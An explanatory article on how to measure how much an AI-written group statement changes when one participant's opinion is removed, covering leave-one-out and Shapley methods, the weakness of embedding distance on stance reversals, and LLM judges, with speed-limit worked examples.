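# Measuring how far a collective statement changes when one person's input is removed

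## What is being compared when one person's input is removed?

A collective statement is a text that an AI system writes to express a group's views, based on what each member wrote. Researchers have built such systems to help people who disagree about political questions find wording that most of them can accept. A member may want to know whether their input made any difference to the statement. One way to find out is to have the same system write the statement again without that person's text and measure how much the result differs from the original. The new version is a counterfactual statement, and comparing it with the original is a leave-one-out comparison.

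Regenerating the statement without one person's input mostly takes computing time. Measuring how much the new text differs from the original is harder, because two texts can differ in wording, in the side they take, in the conditions they attach, or in whose worries they mention, and a large difference in one of these doesn't imply a large difference in the others.

### How opinions become a statement

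A Google DeepMind team built the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with it on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants work in groups of about five on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write an opinion in private, and the opinions average 65 words.

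The machine then works in three steps. First, a language model fine-tuned for the task drafts a batch of candidate statements from all the opinions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 candidates as an example. Second, a personalized reward model takes one member's opinion at a time and predicts how strongly that member would agree with each candidate. This gives a predicted ranking for each member. Third, the machine counts those rankings as ballots in a simulated election, using a rule such as the Schulze method, which compares candidates pair by pair. The counting rule has a property called independence of clones, which means that near-identical candidates do not split the vote between them.

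In the experiments, people also voted by ranking a few of the machine's statements themselves. They then wrote critiques of the winner, which the machine used to draft a revised statement.

One person's opinion therefore enters the machine twice, as material for the drafting and as the basis of a predicted ballot. Removing it from the drafting can alter every candidate statement a little, while removing the ballot either changes the winner or changes nothing. Suppose two candidates remain and three members of a group of five prefer the first. Without one of those three, the vote is tied at two each, and a tie-break decides which statement the group gets. Without one of the two dissenters, the vote is 3–1 and the first candidate still wins. If the original split had been 4–1, no single missing ballot could have changed the winner. Tessler and colleagues conclude in their 2026 paper, from experiments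 that switched off parts of the machine, that the election did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed highly.

A leave-one-out comparison works well for the private first round. Nobody has seen anyone else's text, so the other four opinions would have been the same without the fifth person. In the critique round, however, the others are criticizing a statement that the fifth person helped to shape, and rerunning the software cannot recover the critiques they would have written of a different statement. Tessler and colleagues compared a version of the machine that received the critiques with one that did not, but they withheld everybody's critiques at once. Their experiment therefore measures the value of the critique round to a group but not the contribution of any one member.

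### The comparison written out

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the texts of the n participants and f the system. The collective statement is S = f(x₁, …, xₙ), and S₋ᵢ is the counterfactual version that f writes from all the texts except xᵢ. The influence of participant i is then

D(S, S₋ᵢ)

where D is a distance measure, meaning any rule that gives a number for how different two statements are. It need not be a distance in the mathematician's sense; the number may change, for instance, when the two texts swap places. (D before a bracket is the measure. "Version D", further down, is a text.) Since f drafts its candidates partly at random, two runs on identical inputs already differ, and any effect of a removal has to stand out against this baseline variation.

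The formula does not specify D, and different choices of D give different definitions of influence. Three published uses of the same removal idea show how much these definitions can vary.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a predecessor of the Habermas Machine that silently left out zero, one or two of a group's opinions when it drafted a statement. The researchers then tested whether the people left out agreed with the statement less than the people included. Because they measured agreement, they did not have to compare the wording of any two statements.

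Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, use a yes-or-no rule instead. They give a language model a quiz question with information that suggests an answer, such as a user's suggestion, and then ask the question four more times without it. The information counts as influential if the model gives the suggested answer with it and at most once in the four tries without it. If that answer appears three or four times without the information, the information counts as non-influential, and if it appears twice, the case is left unscored. Information that pushes the model towards some other answer, for example by provoking a correction, also counts as non-influential. Applied to collective statements, this rule would give a zero to a participant whose opinion moved the group's text firmly in the opposite direction, even though that person plainly affected the statement. Whether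 that effect should be called influence depends on what the measurement is meant to find out.

A graded version comes from Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, who study which parts of an input matter to a generated text. They call a rule that turns output text into a number a scalarizer. With a scalarizer that gives the similarity between a text and the original output, their leave-one-out score for a part of the input is

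similarity(S, S) − similarity(S₋ᵢ, S)

or the similarity lost when the system has to do without that part. If the scalarizer is cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers that stand for the texts, equal to 1 when they point the same way), the score is 1 − cos(S, S₋ᵢ).

The choice of scalarizer also affected which parts of the input came out as important, to a varying degree. Some pairs of scalarizers produced almost identical rankings. For BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings, and a score built on a summarization model, the rank correlation was 0.75 on news summaries and 0.83 on question answering, with a different language model used for each task. The log probability of the original output, the only scalarizer that needs access to the model's internal probabilities, clearly differed from the rest. In a survey of 88 machine-learning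 practitioners, significantly more respondents found the BERTScore explanations faithful than the log-probability ones, a preference that the automated tests had not shown. These results come from news articles and encyclopedia passages, and the rankings came from related methods that alter several parts of the input at once, so the figures do not apply to opinions about speed limits. They are still a reason not to assume that every reasonable D will rank participants the same way.

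### One statement and four versions of it

In a constructed example, a group has discussed speed limits and the system has written S: "We support a 20 mph limit near schools if enforcement is funded, and we oppose lower limits elsewhere." The table compares S with four other versions. The last column uses a very crude distance measure, the share of the 18 words in S that are missing from the other version.

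| Version | Text | Change from S | Words of S missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Where there are schools we back a 20 mph limit, so long as its enforcement is paid for; other limits should not be lowered." | Paraphrase | 9 of 18 |
| B | "We oppose a 20 mph limit near schools even if enforcement is funded, and we oppose lower limits elsewhere." | Reversed stance on schools | 1 of 18 |
| C | "We support a 20 mph limit near schools, and we oppose lower limits elsewhere." | Funding condition gone | 4 of 18 |
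| D | S, followed by "Some of us worry about longer journeys." | Minority concern added | 0 of 18 |

A good measure should give a number near zero for version A. Someone who accepted S would have no reason to reject A, so if the system writes A without a participant's input, that participant changed only the phrasing. The measure should give a large number for version B, because the group now opposes the one thing it had supported. Counting missing words ranks the two versions in the wrong order, putting A nine times as far from S as B. No one would seriously propose counting words for this purpose, but the example shows that a rule can be objective and repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

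Versions C and D have no agreed right answer. Take a participant who can live with a 20 mph limit only because somebody will pay for policing it. For that person C is a different policy, and one to vote against. A parent who wants the limit at any price may hardly notice that the condition has gone. Version D leaves the policy exactly as it was, so a council official looking for instructions would find nothing new in it. For the participant who spent five minutes writing about journey times, the extra sentence is the only trace of having taken part. (In practice this last comparison would usually run the other way, with D as the full statement and S as what remains after the removal of the worried participant. Word-counting gives 0 in one direction and 7 missing words out of 25 in the other.)

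Real statements mix these cases. Bakker and colleagues print one on the same subject, drawn from three opinions. One participant wanted lower speed limits in built-up areas and better enforcement. Another wanted lower limits in general because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. A third was content with the current limits, including the reduced ones around schools and parks. According to the resulting statement, present limits are appropriate, enforcement near schools should be stricter, and people need more education about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution. Only the second participant had mentioned fuel or pollution. A rerun without that opinion would probably lose only the sentence on education, which looks like a small change by most standards. Yet that sentence is most of what the second participant contributed to the statement, which doesn't include their request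 for lower limits.

Five kinds of measure could serve as D. Embedding distance takes the least computation. A model assigns each text an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts similar in use lie close together, and the distance is calculated from the angle between the two lists. An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to rate how much two texts differ. A claim-level diff breaks both statements into single assertions and lists which of them the system kept, dropped, added, weakened or reversed. Stance measures place each statement on an axis from disagreement to agreement with the question under discussion and subtract one position from the other. To measure an agreement shift, researchers ask participants how far they agree with each version and take the difference.

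### When two people say the same thing

Removing one person at a time can miss influence that two people share, whichever D is used. Suppose two members of the speed-limit group both insisted on funded enforcement. If only one is removed, the other's text still contains the condition, so the system may well write S again, and D(S, S₋ᵢ) is about zero for each of them. If both are removed, the system writes version C, which lacks a clause that some readers would call the most important part of the statement. Refining D can't fix this, because the two texts being compared when one person is removed are the same.

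Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, give an example with three documents, two with the same good content and one that is worthless. Leave-one-out gives all three a value of about zero, and anyone who discarded the two good ones on that basis would lose all the good content. Zhou and colleagues get the same outcome by definition, because they set out to measure dependence and so count information as non-influential when it reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway.

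Such overlap is common enough to matter, and AI-written input may increase it. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a deliberation platform on which AI representatives can submit opinions for their users. Opinions that the representatives wrote on their own were more alike (mean cosine similarity 0.745 within a deliberation) than opinions that followed an interview with the user on the topic (0.649). In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 such opinions opened with identical words. If those 36 also argued the same case, which a shared opening does not prove, a leave-one-out comparison could show no effect on the outcome for two thirds of the participants.

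Shared opinions hide one person's effect on the drafting more reliably than their effect on the simulated election. Independence of clones protects against near-copies among the candidate statements but does not merge near-copies among the voters, so two people with the same opinion still cast two ballots. In the 3–2 split above, each of the three members of the majority could change the result by leaving, even if all three had written exactly the same thing.

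The usual response is the Shapley value, an idea from the theory of cooperative games. Instead of removing a participant only from the full group, one looks at every possible subgroup, measures what changes when the participant joins it, and averages. With N for the whole group, T for a subgroup that lacks participant i, and v(T) for the score of the statement that the system writes from T, the Shapley value of i is

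φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / C(n−1, |T|)

where the sum runs over all such subgroups and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of them that have the same size as T. The division gives every size of subgroup equal weight.

Suppose two of three participants demand the funding condition, and let v be 1 if the statement contains it and 0 if it does not. Leave-one-out gives all three participants 0. The Shapley value is calculated as if the three joined in random order. Whichever of the two comes first brings the condition in, and each comes first half the time. The two who demanded the condition therefore get ½ each and the third gets 0, which sums to the full value of 1.

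The score also shrinks as more people agree. If ten participants had demanded the condition, each would get a tenth of the credit. Ye and Yoganarasimhan count this among the advantages, and for their purpose it is one. They want platforms to pay reviewers for what each product review adds to an AI summary, and a reviewer who floods a site with copies should not profit. But in a deliberating group, ten people wanting the same thing is a good part of the case for doing it, so a score that falls with each additional supporter needs to be explained carefully to the supporters.

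Exact Shapley values also require many more statements. A leave-one-out comparison takes n + 1, or 6 for a group of five, while exact Shapley values take 2ⁿ − 1, which is 31 for five people and more than a million for twenty. Many of those statements draw on only one or two people, where it is not obvious what a "group statement" means. Ye and Yoganarasimhan's shortcut, Cluster Shapley, uses embeddings to sort similar documents into clusters, computes Shapley values for the clusters as if each were a single document, and divides each cluster's value evenly among its members. They tested it on summaries of Amazon reviews, each covering eight reviews. Simpler rules did badly in that test. Equal shares missed the exact Shapley values by more than 150 percent on average, and shares in proportion to each review's relevance missed them by more than 30 percent. With opinions, dividing evenly risks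 giving equal credit to two people who take opposite sides in nearly the same words, because their texts may land in one cluster.

Neither the exact calculation nor the shortcut specifies v. Ye and Yoganarasimhan deliberately leave it open so that a platform can use readers' ratings, the time people spend on a summary, or a score from a language model, which is what they use in their own tests. Those scores measure how useful one text is. To study influence on the wording instead, one can set v(T) to minus the distance D between S and the statement written from T, so that a participant earns credit for bringing the text closer to S. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do much the same in one of their methods, restricted to neighbouring parts of the input to save computing time. But v then depends on D. If D were based on word counts, a subgroup whose statement paraphrased S would score nine times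 further from the group's position than one whose statement reversed it, and that error would enter the average for every participant.

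## What does the distance between text embeddings pick up, and what does it miss?

Researchers developed text embeddings partly so that two texts could count as similar without sharing words. A paraphrase such as version A should therefore be close to S, and it may well be. But a reversal such as version B tends to be close too, and with some widely used models it is nearly always closer than the paraphrase.

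### From a statement to a distance

An embedding model first splits a statement into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers, called a vector. Several layers of calculation then adjust each vector based on the others, so that "limit" has different numbers in "a 20 mph limit" and in "the limit of my patience". To get one vector for the whole text, the model pools the token vectors, often by averaging them, so a single word and several paragraphs get vectors of the same length.

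What an embedding captures depends on how the model was trained. Developers typically give the model a text along with one that belongs near it and others that don't, then adjust the model until it places the matching text closest. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to place paraphrases close together, which won't necessarily place a question near its correct answer. Much of the training and testing of general-purpose models concerns search, where a good match is a text on the right subject. An article opposing speed limits, for example, may be a good match for someone searching for material on them.

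To compare two vectors u and v, one calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the products sum to 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04. Doubling both entries of v doesn't change the distance, which depends only on the vectors' directions. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Replacing u and v with S and S₋ᵢ gives the score 1 − cos(S, S₋ᵢ) from the previous section.

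This measure is easy to compute and doesn't require anyone to rate or label the texts. A group of five needs only six embeddings and five distance calculations. The same model gives the same distance for the same two texts every time, apart from rounding, regardless of which text comes first.

### Being about the same thing and being acceptable to the same people

Two statements can be close in subject and wording even though no one would endorse both. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, call two texts preferentially similar when the same people would endorse both. They tested how well ordinary embeddings capture this similarity on 11 datasets with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Three datasets are surveys, two on abortion and one on chatbot personalization, in which people wrote opinions and rated statements written by an AI system.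 The other eight come from Remesh and Polis, online platforms where people vote on one another's comments, and cover subjects such as campus protests, Brexit and Seattle's minimum wage.

Each test item is a triplet containing a text the participant wrote (the anchor, a), a statement they rated higher (p), and a statement they rated lower (n). A model gets the triplet right if a is more similar to p than to n, so guessing scores 50 percent. The votes produce about 1.46 million triplets. One Polis conversation, from Bowling Green, supplies 1.36 million of them, which is a good reason to average accuracy over the datasets, as the researchers do.

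Ordinary embeddings carry some information about preferences. Blair and colleagues sorted the Remesh and Polis votes into five bands by the similarity between the voter's own text and the statement. With each of four models, people approved of statements in the closest band roughly 15 to 20 percentage points more often than statements in the most distant band. Someone who ran only this check would probably conclude that embedding distance works.

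To find out where the information comes from, the researchers split each vector into two parts. On any given topic, they assume, a small number of directions in the space reflect stance and values. These make up the preference subspace, and people endorse statements that lie near their own position in it. The remaining directions hold wording, style and whatever else has no bearing on endorsement, which the researchers call nuisance. Write a_S for the part of a that lies in the preference subspace and a_T for the rest. For vectors of length 1, the margin by which p beats n is then exactly

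cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = a_S · (p_S − n_S) + a_T · (p_T − n_T)

The first term is the preference part and the second is the nuisance part. Cosine similarity adds them with equal weight, and the larger one determines the result.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Each text's embedding has three entries, the first for stance and the other two for wording.

| Text | Stance | Wording | Cosine with the original |
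|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28 | 0.96, 0 | 1 |
| Reversal in the same words | −0.28 | 0.96, 0 | 0.84 |
| Agreement in new words | 0.28 | 0.768, 0.576 | 0.82 |

The preference part favours the agreeing text by 0.28 × 0.56 = 0.157, and the nuisance part favours the reversal by 0.96 × 0.192 = 0.184. The reversal is therefore ahead by about 0.03, even though its stance entry is the exact opposite of the original's. If the nuisance part counted half as much, the agreeing text would be ahead.

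### What happens with reversals

A real case from the study looks much the same. The anchor says "It should be legal" and adds that religion "has no place in politics if we truly want to be free". The first comparison text changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" and leaves everything else alone. The second reads "To ensure true freedom, it's crucial that legislation remains secular, without religious influence." The sentence-T5-XL model gives the reversed text a similarity of 0.87 to the anchor and the agreeing one 0.82. (One could object that the agreeing text never says that "it" should be legal, so it isn't a perfect paraphrase. It is still plainly nearer to the anchor's view than a text that wants the thing banned.)

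Blair and colleagues produced 875 such "hard triplets" by having GPT-4o rewrite each of a set of real participants' texts in two ways. The distractor keeps most of the wording but reverses the stance, and the match keeps the stance but changes the wording. The table gives the percentage of triplets that each of four models ordered correctly.

| Model | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
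| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 8.2 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 |

Sentence-T5-XL performs at about chance on the hard triplets, and the other three models do much worse. With BGE-large, the text that contradicts the participant is closer than the text that agrees in almost 94% of cases. Yet on natural triplets, BGE-large is only six points behind the best model.

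A measure can fail like this and still look sound on ordinary data, because people who take the same side tend to use the same words. Opponents of lower speed limits write about journey times and motorists, while supporters write about children and pollution. The nuisance part then points the same way as the preference part, and a measure that tracked only vocabulary would still predict votes better than chance. Ordinary data contain too few texts that use the same words to express the opposite view to reveal the problem.

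The drop in accuracy on the hard triplets shows that wording outweighs stance when the two conflict. The researchers' conclusion that the apparent preference signal comes almost entirely from nuisance may be a little strong, because the triplets set wording against stance about as sharply as possible, and a model could fail them while still containing a good deal of information about stance. In a small set of test pairs, Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found that the stronger models did separate reversals from paraphrases once both shared the same number of words with the original.

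For a leave-one-out comparison, though, the conflict between wording and stance is hard to avoid. The same system writes both statements from nearly the same opinions, so they may well share most of their sentences and differ in a "not" or an "unless", in which case cosine distance can understate an important change. The system's drafting is also partly random, so it may express the same position in different words, and cosine distance can then indicate a change where a reader would find none.

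Versions A and B of the speed-limit statement form a hard triplet with S as the anchor. Jaccard overlap measures shared wording as the number of distinct words two texts have in common divided by the number that occur in either. It is 16/18, or 0.89, for S and B, and 9/32, or 0.28, for S and A. In 2,000 triplets that Blair and colleagues generated with the same prompt, it averaged 0.70 for the distractors and 0.12 for the matches, so B shares more wording with its original than their typical distractor does. B also reverses only one of S's two positions, since both oppose lower limits elsewhere, which leaves less difference in stance for an embedding to pick up. The actual distances depend on the model, but B will probably be closer to S than A is with BGE-large, while there is little reason to expect either order with sentence-T5-XL.

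### Whether newer models do better

The four models in the hard test are not the newest. Blair and colleagues ran 25 models on the natural triplets. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 62.9 percent, and Voyage-4-large, released in January 2026, scored 60.5 percent. Neither beat sentence-T5-XL, from 2022, so being newer or better at search evidently doesn't make a model better at predicting what people will endorse. The study gives no hard-triplet results for the commercial models, so how they handle reversals is unknown.

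Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested a larger recent model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, on a related task. They gave it a claim with an instruction to find arguments for or against it. On one test set, 39.7 percent of the arguments it retrieved were on the right subject but the wrong side. Deleting a word such as "supporting" from the query changed the similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average, so the instruction had hardly any effect. Adding a second model that reads the query and the argument together, as developers often do to improve search results, reduced the errors only to 38.5 percent.

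Training on pairs of opposed arguments cut the errors to 2 percent, but it also made the model over-correct. On a different test set, the share of retrieved arguments that had the right stance but concerned a different claim rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent, and from 7.5 to 22.6 percent with an older model, Instructor-XL. After the training, words like "supports" and "refutes" counted for more and the subject for less. Sparacino and colleagues reduced this problem in the more powerful models by using more varied training examples. The problem matters less when both statements answer the same question, as S and S₋ᵢ do, but it would still matter for a statement like S, which supports a limit in one place and opposes it in another.

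Distance between embeddings can miss hedging as well as outright reversal. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used all-mpnet-base-v2, from the table above, to compare the sentence "Global warming is real" with three others. A sentence calling global warming a hoax had the highest similarity, at 0.81, followed by 0.78 for one saying that there is no doubt it is real and 0.72 for one saying that there is not enough evidence for it. After they trained the model on negated and hedged sentences, the three similarities were 0.39, 0.85 and 0.58, which ranks the sentences as most readers would. The model's average score on four negation tests rose from 32.1 to 54.2. Its average over 56 general tests fell from 58.8 to 57.1, with a larger drop in search, from 43.1 to 35.8.

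Embedding distance can almost completely miss a negation in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two sentences about grant funding that differ only in that one has "may" where the other has "may very well". Their similarity under the SONAR embedding model is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. A single pair proves nothing about averages, but the sentence is about as long and bureaucratic as many in collective statements.

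*PTEB* (2025) used a language model to paraphrase the texts in standard embedding tests, much as version A paraphrases the original. Scores averaged over all the embedding models tested fell on 18 of 20 datasets. Rewording should not affect a measure of meaning, so some of the performance attributed to meaning in those tests must depend on particular words.

Another difficulty is that a collective statement often mentions views that the group as a whole does not hold. Version D reports that "some of us" worry about longer journeys. If removing one participant changed this to "we worry about longer journeys", the statement would attribute a minority's concern to the whole group, but the text would barely differ. Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026), in *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts*, argue that texts score as too similar when they discuss positions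 that they do not endorse. They edited three encyclopedia entries on rival theories of ethics using a set of rules that, among other changes, removed passages about the other theories. Similarity fell in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models. The result illustrates the problem but does little to measure its size, because deleting shared vocabulary would almost inevitably lower similarity, and an entry of over 12,000 words is very different from a group statement.

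### Retraining the model, or learning from votes

Blair and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they had language models write opinions on political and social issues and then rewrite each opinion into a match and a distractor. They adjusted the embedding model to reduce, over these triplets, the penalty

log(1 + e^−(cos(a, p) − cos(a, n)))

which shrinks as the match gets closer to the anchor than the distractor does. In these triplets the wording favours the wrong text, so the penalty falls when the nuisance part counts for less. The researchers prove this for a simplified scorer that multiplies the nuisance part by a weight λ. If the nuisance part favours the distractor on average, whatever the preference parts are, every λ from 0 up to but not including 1 gives a lower expected penalty than cosine similarity, where λ is 1. They also stop training early, after 46 steps on 750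 triplets, because further training would push the weight below zero and start to count shared words against a text.

Training raised sentence-T5-XL's accuracy from 48.3 to 80.0 percent on hard triplets and from 65.2 to 68.6 percent on natural ones. The same GPT-4o prompt produced the hard triplets for training and testing, but two of the researchers' checks suggest that the model didn't just learn patterns specific to that prompt. Training on triplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 80.3 percent on the same test, and two differently worded prompts gave 80.6 and 79.2 percent. The gain on natural triplets is more independent evidence because they involve real people's votes, but it is much smaller.

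The remedy works much better on some models than on others. It raised e5-large-v2's accuracy on hard triplets from 26.7 to 78.7 percent, but BGE-large's only from 6.3 to 32.8 and all-mpnet-base-v2's only from 8.2 to 27.4, both still worse than guessing. GPT-4o sorted a sample of 913 errors that remained in the tuned sentence-T5-XL and attributed 61 percent of them to surface similarity. It attributed another fifth to participants' texts that revealed too little about their views, which no embedding can fix.

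The second remedy leaves the embedding model as it is and learns from participants' votes which directions matter on the topic in question. A matrix L reduces each vector ψ(x) to 20 numbers, and the score for how much the author of text a would like statement x is

−‖Lᵀψ(a) − Lᵀψ(x)‖²

In other words, people like a statement less the further it lies from their own text in the reduced space. Blair and colleagues fitted L separately for each dataset and tested it on participants whose votes they had held back. This projection reached 77.6 percent on natural triplets and 81.1 percent on hard ones, although its training data included no hard triplets. For the example about religion and politics, the projection gave the agreeing text a similarity of 0.99 to the anchor and the reversed text −0.74. After tuning, the similarities were 0.81 and 0.79, so the agreeing text scored only slightly higher.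 Combining the projection with tuning gave 78.0 percent on natural triplets and 87.4 percent on hard ones.

The projection only selects from what the embedding already contains, so the embedding must include information about stance. Plain cosine similarity obscures that information by combining it with everything else in the embedding.

To start tracking what people would endorse, the measure needs labels from people's votes, so it loses the convenience of needing none. On average, about 50 labelled triplets were enough to beat the tuned model, and the benefit levelled off at around 1,000. If five members of a group each ranked four statements, that would make six pairs per person, or 30 triplets. A single group would therefore fall short, while a dozen groups discussing the same question would have plenty. The labels also have to come from the same topic, because a projection for speed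 limits is of no use for abortion.

### Rankings and amounts

All these percentages measure whether the distances fall in the right order. The researchers point out that they tested whether each participant's preferred statement came out closer, and did not establish that the distances are calibrated, meaning that a given distance stands for the same amount of difference wherever it occurs. A leave-one-out score depends on the size of the distances. Saying that one person's removal changed the statement twice as much as another's, or more than a second run on the same inputs would have, requires treating 0.04 as twice 0.02. A measure could order every triplet correctly and still not support such claims.

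The scale of embedding distances differs between models. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, measured the average cosine distance between sentences from the same body of text and got about 0.2 with e5-large, 0.6 with bge-large and 0.8 with all-mpnet. A distance of 0.1 is therefore about half the average distance between two sentences for e5-large, but an eighth of it for all-mpnet. A participant can learn very little from a raw distance reported without such a reference point.

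Blair and colleagues checked how well similarity followed the ratings from 0 to 6 that people had given statements in the three surveys. The rank correlation (1 for a perfect match in order, 0 for none) was between 0.25 and 0.44 for the original model and between 0.39 and 0.61 after tuning. With the projection it reached 0.72 in one abortion survey but only 0.33 in the chatbot survey. These correlations are better evidence about amounts than comparisons of two statements at a time, but they still ignore how far apart the ratings are.

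Ranking the members of one group by influence requires less of the distance measure, since every comparison starts from the same S, but the tests didn't cover this either. In every triplet the anchor was a person's opinion and the correct answer came from that person's ratings, whereas nobody has judged whether S₋₁ or S₋₂ is closer to S. A use closer to the tests would take participant i's opinion as the anchor and check whether S or S₋ᵢ is closer to it. This would show whether the input moved the statement towards that person's view, but not how far. Accuracy would probably be lower than the published figures, because S and S₋ᵢ are likely to be more alike than two statements picked from a survey.

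### One sentence in a long statement

The length of the statement also affects the distance. Suppose that the embedding of a statement is simply the mean c of the vectors of its m sentences. The sum of those vectors is mc. If the system leaves out a sentence with vector e, the sum becomes mc − e and the new mean is

c′ = (mc − e) / (m − 1)

Subtracting c gives the shift:

c′ − c = (c − e) / (m − 1)

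Because of the numerator, removing a sentence unlike the rest moves the mean further than removing one that repeats what the others say, which is what one would want. The denominator makes the shift smaller as the statement gets longer. Removing one sentence moves the mean by c − e in a two-sentence statement like version D, but by only a ninth of c − e in a ten-sentence statement.

Cosine distance shrinks even faster as the statement gets longer, because for small angles it is roughly proportional to the square of the angle. In a simple case, the embeddings of all the other sentences point in one direction and the embedding of the removed sentence is at right angles to them. For a statement of m sentences, the distance between the two versions is then 1 − (m − 1)/√((m − 1)² + 1), or 0.106 for three sentences, 0.030 for five and 0.006 for ten. A participant whose worry takes up one sentence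 out of ten would get a fifth of the score of someone whose worry takes up one out of five, even if the two sentences were identical.

The same reasoning works for a phrase if the model averages over words. Removing r words from a text of L words moves the mean by r/(L − r) times the difference between c and the average vector of the removed words. Version C drops the funding condition, which is four of the 18 words in S, so the factor is 4/14, or 0.29. In a statement of 150 words it would be 4/146, or 0.03, even though the condition matters just as much to the person who insisted on it.

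Averaging the vectors of separately embedded sentences approximates a real model's embedding of the whole text quite well, though not exactly, because in a real model each word's vector also depends on the words around it. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) reconstructed document vectors from sentence vectors and accounted for 87.6 percent of the variation on average, across eight models and five kinds of text. Gao and colleagues prove that, for a plain average, the more the sentences differ from one another, the further the typical sentence lies from the text's vector. They then tested this on ten-sentence texts that bge-large encoded whole, and found a rank correlation of 0.88 between how much the sentences differed and how far the typical sentence lay from the text's vector. The embedding of a statement that covers many different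 concerns therefore represents each of them poorly.

Lee and colleagues also ran something close to a leave-one-out comparison, though with sentences instead of participants. They deleted parts of documents and measured the cosine similarity between each shortened document and its original. When they cut half of the sentences from the middle, the median similarity was still 95 percent.

The position of the cut also mattered. Removing the first half of the sentences left a median similarity 10.6 percent lower than removing the second half. In a separate analysis, the opening sentences still had the most weight after the researchers shuffled the order, so the effect doesn't come only from writers putting important things first. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that, with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on one dataset, the embedding of a whole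 text had a similarity of 0.87 to its beginning, 0.75 to its middle and 0.73 to its end. If a system puts the agreed policy first and the minority's concerns last, as in version D, removing the person who raised such a concern deletes the sentence that the embedding weights least.

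## How well can a language model judge the difference between two statements?

An LLM judge reads both statements together and can follow an instruction such as "ignore differences in wording", whereas an embedding model processes each statement separately, without information about the comparison's purpose. A capable judge should therefore easily recognize that version A only paraphrases S while version B reverses part of it. Versions C and D are harder because how much they differ from S depends on what the instruction tells the judge to look for.

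### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is to instruct the judge to give one overall score. *PoLi-RL* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical five-point scale, adopted from earlier work, on which a 3 means that two texts are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information, and a 4 means that they differ only in unimportant details. Version C, which lacks the funding condition, gets a 3 if the condition is important and a 4 if it isn't. Participants may well disagree about whether it is important. The judge has to classify it one way or the other, and the score alone doesn't show which classification it used or why.

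A rubric has several scores, such as stance, reasons, conditions and tone. The ratings below are invented and run from 0 (no difference) to 4 (as different as possible).

| Version | Stance | Reasons | Conditions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

B gets a 2 for conditions because "if enforcement is funded" has become "even if enforcement is funded". D gets a 1 for tone because its wording is slightly less confident. A rubric covers only the kinds of change its designer thought of. This one has no column for who holds a view, so the judge may have nowhere to record a change from "some of us worry" to "we worry".

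The third option is to show the judge S with two counterfactual versions and ask which is nearer to S. A group of five has ten such pairs, enough to rank all five participants. The ranking doesn't show how much each participant changed the statement, so even the one at the top may have changed it very little. The choices also depend on the criterion. D is nearer to S than C is if the judge is asked about the policy, but C is nearer if the judge is asked whose worries the statement mentions.

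Finally, the judge can compare S and S₋ᵢ from a named participant's point of view. It reads that person's opinion along with both statements and estimates which one the person would find more representative, and by how much. The score for C should therefore depend on whether that person had insisted on funded enforcement. This score is a prediction of one person's reaction, often from only a few sentences of their writing, and no longer a measure of how far the text moved.

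### Similar in what respect?

Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, explain why a single overall score is ambiguous. Suppose that two texts s₁ and s₂ can be similar or dissimilar in several separate respects c₁, c₂ and so on. A rater's overall similarity is then

Σ wᵢ · sim_cᵢ(s₁, s₂), with Σ wᵢ = 1

where wᵢ is the weight that the rater gives to respect cᵢ. Raters choose their own weights and don't report them.

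The same formula works for differences. A council official might give half the weight to stance and half to conditions. With the invented ratings above, B differs from S by 3, C by 2 and D by 0. A participant who cares mostly about journey times might give 0.7 to reasons and 0.1 to each of the others, which makes D the most different at 2.2, followed by B at 0.6 and C at 0.4. The two people agree on every entry in the table but disagree about which version changed most. An LLM judge asked for a single score without instructions about weights also has to weight the different aspects somehow.

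Deshpande and colleagues propose judging the similarity of two texts in one respect at a time, a task they call conditional semantic textual similarity. A large green ball and a small green avocado, for example, are similar in colour but not in size. They paired image captions and had crowdworkers write one condition under which each pair was similar and one under which it wasn't. Other workers then rated the similarity under each condition from 1 to 5, producing a dataset of 18,908 rated items.

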